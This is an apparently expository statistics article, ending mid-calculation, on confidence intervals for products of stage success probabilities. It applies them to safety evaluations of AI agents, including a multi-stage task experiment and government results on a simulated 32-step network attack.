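# Error propagation and confidence intervals for products of estimated stage probabilities

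## Why success rates are estimated stage by stage

Many tasks consist of steps that have to succeed one after another. An intruder, for example, has to find a weakness in a network before exploiting it, and get inside before copying files. When success at the whole task is too rare to observe directly, analysts can test each step separately, estimate the chance of passing it, and multiply the estimates. Engineers use this approach to study rare failures of machines and structures. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to AI agents, which are language models joined to software that prompts them repeatedly and lets them act on a computer. Each estimate comes from a limited number of tests, so it has sampling error. Error propagation is the study of how these errors affect the product. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data by a fixed rule, that contains the true value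 in at least a stated share of repeated experiments.

The obvious alternative to multiplying stage probabilities is to let the agent attempt the whole task from start to finish, without help, and count how often it succeeds. These attempts, called full runs, work well for tasks the agent completes fairly often, but badly for the tasks that worry safety evaluators most, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure, because the agent usually fails every run.

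A record of no successes in n runs does not show that the probability of success is zero. If the true probability is p and the runs are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest probability under which such a record would still turn up one time in twenty. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula, in which α stands for the accepted rate of error:

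upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For α = 0.05 the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons with no recorded complications, for n above 30.

The formula can also give the number of runs a test needs. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs 2,995 full runs, all of them failures. A claim of less than once in 10,000 needs almost 30,000. A shorter test with no successes cannot exclude higher success rates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example of the same problem. An established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of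 every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new contrast agent at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Nothing in the record suggests that the new one is worse, but 167 patients are too few to rule that out.

### The product rule

Dividing the task into stages reduces the number of runs needed. (Authors also speak of milestones, subtasks or components.) Suppose that an agent can complete the task only by passing k stages in a fixed order. The probability of completing it is then

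P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where p₁ is the probability of passing the first stage and every later factor is the probability of passing that stage given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones. These factors are the stage probabilities. If each of four stages has a probability of 0.1, the whole task succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and an evaluator who relies on full runs will wait 10,000 runs on average for a single success. An evaluator who can test the stages separately will wait ten runs on average at each, or forty in all. The resulting estimate of P also varies less than one from full runs, though by how much depends on how the runs are spread over the stages.

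Each factor has to be conditional on success at the earlier stages because success at one stage is usually correlated with success at the next. Suppose that in 10% of runs of a two-stage task, the agent finds a strategy that works for both stages, and in all other runs it fails at the first. The agent passes the first stage in 10% of runs and the second stage also in 10% of runs. Multiplying these two figures gives 1%, but the agent completes the task in 10% of runs. The correct second factor is 1, since every run that passes the first stage also passes the second. With conditional factors, the product rule does not require the stages to be independent.

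The rule assumes that every route to success goes through all the stages in the stated order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives crosswords as a case where this assumption fails, because a solver can fill in the words in any order. For a task like that, the product measures the probability of succeeding by only one path, so it underestimates the overall probability of success. In the paper's experiments, the product was too low even on tasks chosen for being sequential.

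### Prepared starts and the transport assumption

To estimate the fourth factor, an evaluator needs runs that have passed the first three stages, but full runs may rarely or never get that far. Phuong and colleagues, who introduced the method for AI agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), therefore set up the computer as if the agent had already completed the earlier stages and let it continue from there. These prepared starts supply data on every stage, including stages the agent has never reached by itself.

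The preparation can come from a human, who writes a model ("golden") solution to the earlier stages, or from the agent, in which case the evaluator picks at random among the agent's own runs that passed them. The second method stays closer to the product rule, because the conditional probability is an average over the situations the agent actually reaches, and a human solution provides only one such situation, perhaps not a typical one. Højmark and colleagues compare the approach with subset simulation, a reliability engineering technique that also breaks a rare event into a chain of more probable ones but draws its intermediate states from the conditional distribution. The second method requires the agent to have some successes, however. If it never passes the first stage, all later starts have to come from a human.

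Using such runs to bound the risk of real attempts relies on what Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call the transport assumption, which is that success rates measured from prepared starts are at least as high as those the agent would have in real attempts. If a prepared start makes a stage easier than it would really be, the upper bound is higher than necessary but still safe. The bound is too low if the prepared start makes the stage harder, which could happen if the human solution left out notes or tools that the agent would have made along the way, or if the agent improved over repeated attempts.

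A hidden common cause can have the same effect, as in the two-stage task above. A fresh run that begins at the second stage uses the winning strategy only one time in ten, so the evaluator measures 0.1 where the correct factor is 1. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 then gives 1% for a task that the agent completes 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a case of this type to show that an upper bound on the average success rate is too weak. They require the measured rate to be an upper bound whatever has happened earlier in the attempt, and they note that the stage tests do not check this. An evaluator could compare prepared starts with full runs that reached the same stage, but only where such runs exist, and evaluators usually prepare starts because such runs are scarce.

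### Limits for a single stage

Even if the transport assumption holds, each stage probability is estimated from only a few runs. The natural estimate is the share of successes, p̂, and textbooks usually give it a 95% interval based on the normal distribution, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs. This interval is a poor choice for the small samples common in agent testing. If no run succeeds, its width is zero, which implies that success is impossible. A larger sample does not always make the interval more reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that when the true probability is 0.005, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but 79.2% of the time with 592.

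The exact Clopper-Pearson method uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in n independent runs with the same success probability p. Its upper limit after x successes is the value of p at which x or fewer successes would have probability α. For three successes in ten runs and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.607, so an agent with that true stage probability would pass three times or fewer in 5% of such tests. When x = 0, the limit simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n), which is 0.259 for ten runs at the same α. The rule of three would give 0.3, which is rather too high for such a small sample.

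Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about p before the test, and use the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The usual prior for a probability is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). After x successes in n runs, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a + x and b + n − x, so the prior acts like a + b earlier runs, of which a were successes. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) show in *The Bayesian Way* that the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with more weight on the observed rate as n grows.

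Analysts who want to put in as little information as possible commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all values of p alike, while the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 1/2) puts more of its weight near 0 and 1. The table shows the intervals from both priors and from the exact method for three possible results of ten runs. *Ensemble confidence intervals for binomial proportions* (Park and Leemis, 2019) gives the exact and Jeffreys intervals for three successes. Those for seven follow by exchanging successes and failures, and the remaining entries come from the formulas above. For zero successes, the lower end is set at 0.

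| Successes in 10 runs | Exact upper limit, one-sided 95% | Exact interval, two-sided 95% | Uniform prior, two-sided 95% | Jeffreys prior, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.259 | 0 to 0.308 | 0 to 0.285 | 0 to 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.607 | 0.067 to 0.652 | 0.109 to 0.610 | 0.093 to 0.606 |
| 7 | 0.913 | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.390 to 0.891 | 0.394 to 0.907 |

All the intervals are wide. Their upper ends hardly differ between the two priors when there are three successes, but differ by almost a third when there are none. Winkler and colleagues say that supposedly neutral priors generally give conflicting answers for records without successes, because the data contain so little to override them. They recommend a prior that reflects real knowledge of the case, which is easier to find for a contrast agent with a well-studied predecessor than for a new AI model on a new task.

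### What the percentages mean

The exact limits are confidence limits and the Bayesian limits are credible limits, so "95%" means something different for each. For confidence limits, p is a fixed unknown number, and a 95% upper limit is calculated by a method that gives a limit below p in at most 5% of repeated experiments, whatever the value of p. A 95% upper credible limit is the number below which the posterior distribution of p, based on the prior and the data, places 95% of its probability. It does not guarantee an error rate at any particular value of p.

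After ten failures, the 95% upper credible limit is 0.238 under the uniform prior and 0.171 under the Jeffreys prior. If the true stage probability is 0.2, ten failures in a row happen in 10.7% of tests. Each time, an analyst who uses the Jeffreys prior reports a limit below the truth, about twice as often as "95%" might suggest. The exact limit of 0.259 is above the true value here, and any true value above that limit would produce ten failures less than 5% of the time. But exact intervals are usually wider than they need to be, so Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys interval, or a similar one due to Wilson, for samples of up to 40. They want an interval that is about right on average, which is reasonable for many purposes. Someone who has to certify that a risk lies below a threshold has more reason to accept a wider interval in exchange for the exact method's guarantee.

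Limits also differ in how they divide the permitted error. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is the same as a one-sided 97.5% limit. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that with no successes the lower end is zero, so an interval that software reports as 95% really has 97.5% confidence. For ten failures and no successes, the exact one-sided upper limit is 0.259 at 95% confidence and 0.308 at 97.5%. Phuong and colleagues reported one-sided 97.5% credible limits, so their figures are not directly comparable with 95% confidence limits.

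Suppose an agent passes the first of two stages in three runs out of ten, and the second in seven out of ten. The product of the observed rates, known as the plug-in estimate, is 0.21. Multiplying the one-sided exact limits from the table gives 0.55, but the confidence level of this product is not obvious. If the two sets of runs are independent, the method guarantees only that both limits hold in about 90% of repeated experiments. However, the true product can be below the product of the limits even when one limit fails, if the other is far enough above the true rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that combining limits of this kind makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. If all ten runs fail at each of four stages, the plug-in estimate is zero, while the four limits of 0.259 multiply to about 1 in 220. The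 problem is to find what limit holds for the product, given limits for each factor.

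## Ten agent tasks with known success rates: how sampling error compounds

When the stage estimates are independent, an exact formula gives how far the plug-in estimate of the product typically falls from the true value. Højmark and colleagues tested the product on ten tasks that agents completed often enough for full runs to give a rough estimate of the true success rate. Their results contain sampling error, which the formula describes, and a second kind of error that it leaves out.

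### The variance of a product

Suppose an evaluator makes nᵢ independent runs at stage i and uses separate runs for every stage. The observed rate p̂ᵢ then has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. Because the estimates are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so the plug-in estimate is right on average whenever the product rule holds. In the same way, the mean of the squared product equals the product of the mean squares, each of which is pᵢ² plus the variance of p̂ᵢ. Subtracting P² and dividing by P² gives

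relative variance = (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_k) − 1, with rᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢpᵢ)

The square root of this is the relative standard error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value. Each rᵢ is the squared relative standard error of one stage. When pᵢ is small, rᵢ is close to 1/(nᵢpᵢ), or one over the expected number of successes at that stage.

With two stages, the formula is r₁ + r₂ + r₁r₂. The first-order approximation, or delta method, drops cross terms such as r₁r₂, leaving r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k. The same sum appears on the logarithmic scale because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the variances of independent terms add, and the variance of log p̂ᵢ is approximately rᵢ. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use this version to compare a product of stage rates with the success rate of full runs. The full-run rate adds one more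 term of the same form. They recommend this version only for planning, because runs often share tasks or starting states and so are not independent.

With four stages, ten runs each and a success probability of 0.5 at every stage, each rᵢ is 0.1. The first-order variance is 0.4, which gives a relative standard error of 63%. The exact variance is 1.1⁴ − 1 = 0.464, which gives 68%. The approximation is good enough here, but the choice of scale still matters. An evaluator who sees five successes at every stage estimates P at 0.0625. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from −0.015 to 0.140, which includes impossible negative probabilities. On the log scale, the same calculation divides and multiplies the estimate by 3.45, giving an interval of 0.018 to 0.216.

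If every stage probability is 0.1, each rᵢ is 0.9. The relative standard error is 190% to first order, but the exact figure is √(1.9⁴ − 1), or 347%. The cross terms, which represent errors at several stages pushing the product in the same direction, now make up most of the variance.

Even the exact figure gives a poor idea of what an evaluator would see. Ten runs at one stage all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and one stage without successes makes the product zero, so 82% of evaluations give an estimate of zero. The smallest estimate above zero comes from one success in ten at every stage, and it equals the true value of 1 in 10,000. About 2% of evaluations give this estimate, and the other 16% give one that is too high, sometimes many times too high. The estimate is right on average only because these overestimates balance the zeros. A log scale doesn't help, because zero has no logarithm.

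To reduce the relative standard error to 50%, the evaluator would need 157 runs at each stage, or 628 in all. The evaluator would need about 40,000 full runs to achieve the same precision.

### Stage runs against full runs

Højmark and colleagues prove that N runs at each stage give an estimate with no more variance than N full runs. Write xᵢ for 1/pᵢ − 1, the number of failures to expect for each success. The relative variance from full runs is (1/P − 1)/N, and since 1/P is the product of the factors 1 + xᵢ, the claim becomes

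(x₁ + … + x_k)/N ≤ [(1 + x₁) … (1 + x_k) − 1]/N

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left-hand sum plus nonnegative terms, so the inequality holds. But the left-hand side is only a first-order approximation to the variance of a product of independent variables, and the proof presents it as the variance itself. The omitted terms are positive, so the true variance of the stage estimate is higher than the value used in the proof.

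The conclusion still holds when the left-hand side is written exactly, as (1 + x₁/N) … (1 + x_k/N) − 1. Multiplied out, this has the same terms as the right-hand side, except that a term combining j of the x's is divided by Nʲ on the left and by N on the right. Since Nʲ is at least N, no term on the left is larger than the matching term on the right. The two sides are equal only if N = 1 or if at most one stage can fail.

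This comparison allows N runs at every stage, so it sets k × N stage runs against N full runs. The two take the same time if every full run takes as long as k stages, as it may when an agent carries on after a fatal mistake. Full runs that end at the first failure take less time. With stage probabilities of 0.5, such a run attempts 1.875 stages on average, so 40 stage runs take as long as 21 full runs. The relative standard error is then 84% for the full runs and 68% for the stage runs. With stage probabilities of 0.1, 40 stage runs take as long as 36 full runs, and the relative standard error is about 1,670% for the full runs and 347% for the stage runs. In more than 99% of cases, all 36 full runs fail.

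### Dividing the runs among stages

The advantage can disappear when the stages differ in difficulty and each gets the same number of runs. To first order, the best allocation of a fixed total number of runs minimizes the sum of xᵢ/nᵢ. It sets nᵢ in proportion to √xᵢ, so harder stages get more runs, but less than in proportion to their difficulty. If a run at stage i costs cᵢ, nᵢ is instead proportional to √(xᵢ/cᵢ).

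Suppose one stage has a success probability of 0.1 and three others have 0.9, so P is 0.0729. Then √xᵢ is 3 for the hard stage and 1/3 for each easy one, so under the rule the hard stage gets about three quarters of the runs. The table compares ways of allocating 40 stage attempts and gives the exact standard error for each. Full runs stop at the first failure.

| Use of the budget | Relative standard error |
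|---|---|
| Ten runs at every stage | 98% |
| 28 runs at the hard stage, four at each easy stage | 66% |
| Full runs, hard stage first (about 31 runs) | 64% |
| Full runs, hard stage last (about 12 runs) | 105% |

When the hard stage comes first, most full runs fail early and use few resources, so they do much better than an equal division and slightly better than a weighted one. When it comes last, the agent has to complete three easy stages before each attempt at the hard one, and prepared starts let it skip them. To first order, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that stage runs divided according to the square-root rule never have more variance than full runs using the same total resources, whatever the order of the stages. The comparison leaves out the work of building the prepared starts, which may be considerable if a human has to write them.

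The rule depends on probabilities that the evaluator does not yet know, so in practice the evaluator first needs a few runs at each stage. The rule also applies only to estimating P. For setting an upper limit on P from a record without successes, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that an equal division is best when risks are small, provided that every failure sends the agent back to the start.

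### The ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They chose ten tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the one before, and adapted several of them from GAIA, a set of test questions for general AI assistants. In "scavenger hunt", for example, the agent moves through a series of folders and solves a puzzle in each to find the next. In "Freon volume", it has to find quantities of a refrigerant under different conditions. In "agent script", it edits a short program, runs it, and edits it again in response to the output.

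For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs of up to 30 messages and 100 runs at every stage. Runs at later stages began from the agent's own successful runs, picked at random. The prompt was the same throughout and told the agent to submit an answer at each stage. The researchers graded the full runs twice. Under strict grading, a run counted only if the agent submitted the right answer at every stage, in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer mattered. They calculated the upper limits with the Bayesian method of Phuong and colleagues.

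| Task | Stages | Model | Full runs, strict grading | Product of stage rates | 97.5% upper limit | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Debugging program | 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.452 | 0.400 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | GPT-4o | 0.720 | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
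| Secret Santa | 3 | GPT-4o | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.398 | 0.480 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.790 |
| Food sales | 2 | GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.950 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | GPT-4o | 0.270 | 0.248 | 0.328 | 0.290 |
| Freon volume | 2 | GPT-4o | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.910 |
| Double then double | 8 | GPT-3.5 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.960 |

The full-run rate is above the upper limit for one task (agent script) under strict grading and for seven tasks under outcome grading. Some of these misses could be due to chance, because the full-run rates are also estimates, from 100 runs.

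The single miss under strict grading depends on one successful run. If the true rate were at the limit of 0.003, 100 full runs would still produce at least one success 26% of the time. Still, there is some reason to think the stage estimate was off. Only seven of the 100 first-stage runs succeeded, and the researchers judged all seven solutions poor. Starting from these solutions, the agent passed the second stage about 1% of the time. When the team repeated the second stage from a human-written solution, the product rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, which implies that the agent now passed that stage more than half the time. The full-run rate of 1% is between these two products. The variance formula does not account for this source of error because it treats the 100 second-stage runs as independent, although they shared seven starting points.

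Newer agents are also sensitive to the quality of the work they take over. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models programming tasks that another agent had submitted as finished, although its work failed hidden tests. On one of the two benchmarks, the models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch. This is a harsher test than the one in agent script, where the earlier work had passed its check.

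### Which misses are noise

The same calculation applies to the seven misses under outcome grading. If the true rate for Collatz sequence were exactly at the upper limit, 100 full runs would give a result at least as high as the observed one almost half the time. The corresponding probability is about 37% for marathon pace and about 6% for Secret Santa. The other four misses are much harder to attribute to chance, because the probability is 0.4% for agent script, 0.1% for food sales, and far lower for scavenger hunt and freon volume.

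This test is lenient, because a true rate at the upper limit is already an unfavourable case for the stage estimate. A direct comparison of the full-run rate with the product, allowing for sampling error in both, gives a gap of about 1.5 standard errors for marathon pace and Collatz sequence, but 2.5 for Secret Santa. So of the seven misses, two are within sampling error, one is doubtful and four are real. The product is also below the outcome rate in all ten tasks, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 experiments if errors in both directions were equally likely. Under strict grading it is below in eight and above in two, which is much weaker evidence of a systematic error.

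Freon volume shows how sampling error and bias differ. If its two stages were equally difficult, each would have a probability of about 0.746, and the formula would give the product a standard error of 0.046. The upper limit would then be near 0.646, close to the reported 0.649, so sampling error alone roughly explains the limit. But the outcome rate is 0.91, which is 0.35 above the product, or nearly eight standard errors. With 10,000 runs per stage instead of 100, the standard error would shrink to 0.005 but the gap would remain, so the interval would only narrow around the same wrong estimate.

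### Successful runs that miss a stage

The researchers graded the same full runs twice, so the difference between the two success counts is the number of runs that reached the right answer without satisfying the stage requirements. There were 33 such runs in freon volume, 33 in scavenger hunt and 22 in food sales, but none in double then double, where the agent only has to keep doubling a number. Over all ten tasks, 121 of the 582 runs with a correct final answer, or about one in five, failed strict grading.

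These runs succeeded in several ways. In one task, an intermediate question had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier stages could still guess correctly one time in 12. In a maths problem, the researchers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Models sometimes correctly predicted a program's output without running it. In other cases, the agent may have done the work of a stage but not submitted the result, or submitted it in the wrong format. These last cases are grading errors that better checks could remove. The others are real routes to success that a fixed list of stages excludes.

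How much this matters depends on the task. One of the tests by Phuong and colleagues asks an agent to download wallet software, create a Bitcoin wallet and generate an address, steps that can hardly be done in any other order. In another, the agent builds a web product. The list of stages places signing up for an online recipe service before installing the web framework Flask, though the agent could just as well do either first. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow with task complexity.

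This bias is dangerous in a safety evaluation because a product that is too low makes the agent look less capable than it is. The same paper reports an even larger underestimate for expert selection, in which a human chooses among the agent's proposed next steps. An evaluator can reduce the bias by defining stages only as results that every successful attempt must produce, leaving out those that are merely convenient to check. If the agent completes some full runs, the evaluator can estimate the remaining bias by grading those runs both by stage and end to end.

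### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-task experiment with newer models. Peng and colleagues reviewed nine recent studies of long tasks and found none in which researchers had measured stage rates, multiplied them to predict overall success, and compared the prediction with full runs on realistic tasks. Their review does not include the 2024 experiment, in which researchers took all three steps.

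The closest later test is *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026). It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in three software set-ups each, on 100 chains of three to five related bugs from Python projects. In one condition, the agent attempted each bug with correct fixes for all the earlier bugs already in place. In another, it worked through the chain on top of its own code. A chain counted as solved only if the agent fixed every bug in it. In the first condition, the attempts at different bugs are separate runs, so the share of solved chains estimates the average product of the stage probabilities. That share was 20.0%, compared with 17.0% when the agents built on their own code.

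Here the product was slightly too high, whereas in 2024 it was too low. The difference in grading probably explains much of this. Jin and colleagues in effect used strict grading, since an agent that skipped a bug got no credit for the chain, and the 2024 estimates were also close under strict grading. The gap is also small, and with 100 chains the standard error for one model in one set-up is about four percentage points. Still, the share of solved chains was lower with the agent's own code in 17 of the 21 combinations, and a fix that passes its tests may well leave the code in a worse state for the next bug than the official fix does.

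Multiplying stage success rates can mislead if the later rates are not conditional on earlier success. In the same data, GPT-5.5, working on its own code in chains of three bugs, fixed 62.5% of the first bugs, 40.5% of the second and 28.2% of the third. The product of these rates is 7%, but the model solved 23% of all chains. The second and third rates include attempts that followed a failure on an earlier bug, so they are not conditional in this way.

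With prepared starts, the rates were 61.2%, 70.4% and 75.9%, which multiply to 33%, but the share of solved chains was 24%. The product is too high because it multiplies rates averaged over different chains. Peng and colleagues warn against this and recommend multiplying within each task before averaging. The gap may be this large because of how the chains were chosen. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had solved more than half of the bugs from prepared starts. A chain of three could therefore contain one very hard bug but seldom two, so the hard bugs were spread over many chains, where a single one was enough to make the chain fail.

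Other recent results provide weaker evidence about the product. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that agents often fail in a full pipeline at stages they solve reliably in isolation, but each result comes from three trials. Three successes out of three give a plug-in rate of 1 and an estimated standard error of zero, but the exact 95% lower limit is 0.37. A pipeline of several such stages could therefore fail often even if the agent were as able at each stage as it is in isolation. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine models on programming tasks of 5 to 15 dependent steps, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5%. Every step began from the agent's own earlier code, so there are no success rates from prepared starts whose product could be compared with that figure.

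All these comparisons involve tasks that agents complete fairly often. In the 2024 experiment, nine of the ten tasks had a success rate of at least 20% even under strict grading, and the tenth had a single success. Checking a predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 in the same way would take about 40,000 full runs, even to get a relative standard error of 50%.

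## A 32-step simulated network attack: when few runs reach the later stages

Evaluators can also estimate stage probabilities without prepared starts, by recording how far each full run gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, does this with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and tries to take full control of it through a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders and the agent pays no penalty for triggering alerts, so success does not show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

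In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

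In the summer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts. CAISI (2026) also mentions an earlier result of 7 in 10 without naming the model. That model was probably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on this network according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The table adds exact two-sided 95% intervals for the success rate.

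| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps | Completions in 10 runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 | 0 to 0.308 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 | 0.067 to 0.652 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 | 0.262 to 0.878 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 | 0.067 to 0.652 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 | 0.003 to 0.445 |

The intervals overlap so much that the completions alone do not show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the older one. If nine completions fell at random among the 20 runs of the two versions, the newer one would get six or more 18% of the time. The better evidence is that the newer version also solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, after the older version had failed to solve it.

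### Why the stage rates cancel

Since AISI follows each run step by step, it might seem that the extra detail could narrow these intervals. It cannot do so by itself. Suppose an evaluator makes n full runs, of which x₁ pass the first stage, x₂ also pass the second, and so on up to x_k, the number that finish. The observed rate at each stage is the number of runs that pass it divided by the number that reach it, and the plug-in estimate is

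(x₁/n) × (x₂/x₁) × … × (x_k/x_(k−1)) = x_k/n

Every count except n and x_k appears once above the line and once below it, so the product is simply the share of full runs that succeed. An analyst who divides the same runs into 4 stages or 32 gets the same answer. (Separate Bayesian priors on the stages can upset this cancellation, unless the analyst chooses priors that fit together.)

The next table uses invented counts for four blocks of eight steps. The counts are compatible with a model that finishes 3 of 10 runs and completes 22 steps on average, as the first version of Mythos Preview did.

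| Steps | Runs that reach the block | Runs that pass it | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.555 to 0.997 |
| 9 to 16 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.400 to 0.972 |
| 17 to 24 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.184 to 0.901 |
| 25 to 32 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.194 to 0.994 |
| All 32 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.067 to 0.652 |

The breakdown shows that the third block stops more runs than any other. But if nothing else is known about the stage probabilities, the share of completed runs has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate based on these counts. Multiplying the blocks' one-sided 95% upper limits gives 0.82, which is looser than the limit of 0.607 calculated directly from 3 completions in 10 runs.

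Running the blocks separately would still give a more precise estimate. If the observed rates in the table were the true ones, ten separate runs of each block would give the product a relative standard error of 39%, compared with 48% for ten full runs. Part of this gain comes from making 40 block attempts instead of the 30 in the table. With 30 attempts divided equally among the blocks, the relative standard error would be about 46%.

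An analyst who assumes that all steps are equally hard can use the step counts to estimate how often the model would finish the whole task. Opus 4.6 passed about 160 steps in its ten runs, and each run ended at a step it did not pass. The estimated pass rate is therefore 160/170, or 0.94 per step, and the model would finish about 14% of its runs. The direct estimate is zero, because none of the ten runs finished. But if the model almost never passes one of the steps, its true completion rate is close to zero, however well it does on the others.

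Some evidence suggests that the steps do differ in this way. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI adds that the record of steps does not explain such a stall. The model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going. Knowing where runs end still helps in choosing what to test next.

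### Attrition at the later stages

Statisticians call the loss of runs along the way attrition. In the invented table, ten runs reach the first block and four reach the last, so the interval for the last block is wide, from 0.194 to 0.994. If no run had reached the last block, its observed success rate would be undefined (zero divided by zero), and the evaluator would need prepared starts to estimate it.

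The published averages suggest that there is little evidence about the later steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 steps in all, and its three completed runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Some of the seven may have gone much further than others, but the three completed runs probably provide much of the evidence about the last few steps.

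The average number of steps completed is also a poor guide to the chance of finishing. It equals the sum, over all 32 steps, of the share of runs that pass each step. An average of 16 could mean that every run stops halfway, which gives a success rate of 0, or that half the runs finish and the rest fail at the first step, which gives a success rate of 0.5. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 differ by only one step on average, but Kimi K3 finished a run and Opus 4.6 did not. That difference of one run in ten could easily be chance.

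The runs that reach a late stage may not be typical, perhaps because the agent found an unusually good approach early on. The product allows for this, but the observed rate may not apply to runs started at that stage from a prepared state. A token limit complicates the comparison further, since a run that reaches step 25 with few tokens left may fail there even if the step is easy.

### When a token limit stops a run

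Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients leave a study before its end. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, their standard method, multiplies the survival rates for successive periods and calculates each rate only from patients still under observation. Records that end before the outcome is known are called censored. Greenwood's formula, published in 1926 in a study of cancer, gives the approximate variance of the product. For stages, let nᵢ be the number of runs with a known outcome at stage i and dᵢ the number that fail there. Then

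variance ≈ P̂² × [d₁/(n₁(n₁ − d₁)) + … + d_k/(n_k(n_k − d_k))]

where P̂ is the product of the observed rates. The sum in brackets is the first-order relative variance given earlier, with observed rates in place of the true ones and fewer runs at each later stage.

If no run is censored, nᵢ is the number of runs that passed the previous stage, x_(i−1), and nᵢ − dᵢ is xᵢ. Each term then becomes

(x_(i−1) − xᵢ)/(x_(i−1)xᵢ) = 1/xᵢ − 1/x_(i−1)

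When these terms are added, all but 1/x_k − 1/n cancel. Multiplying by (x_k/n)² gives P̂(1 − P̂)/n, the ordinary binomial variance. For 3 completions in 10, the standard error is 0.145 with or without the stages. With no completions, the formula divides by zero, so an exact limit is needed instead.

The cancellation fails if some runs are censored. Suppose that, of the three runs that ended in the third block of the invented table, one really failed and the other two reached the token limit while still working. Five runs now have a known outcome at that block, and four of them passed. The estimate becomes

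9/10 × 7/9 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.42

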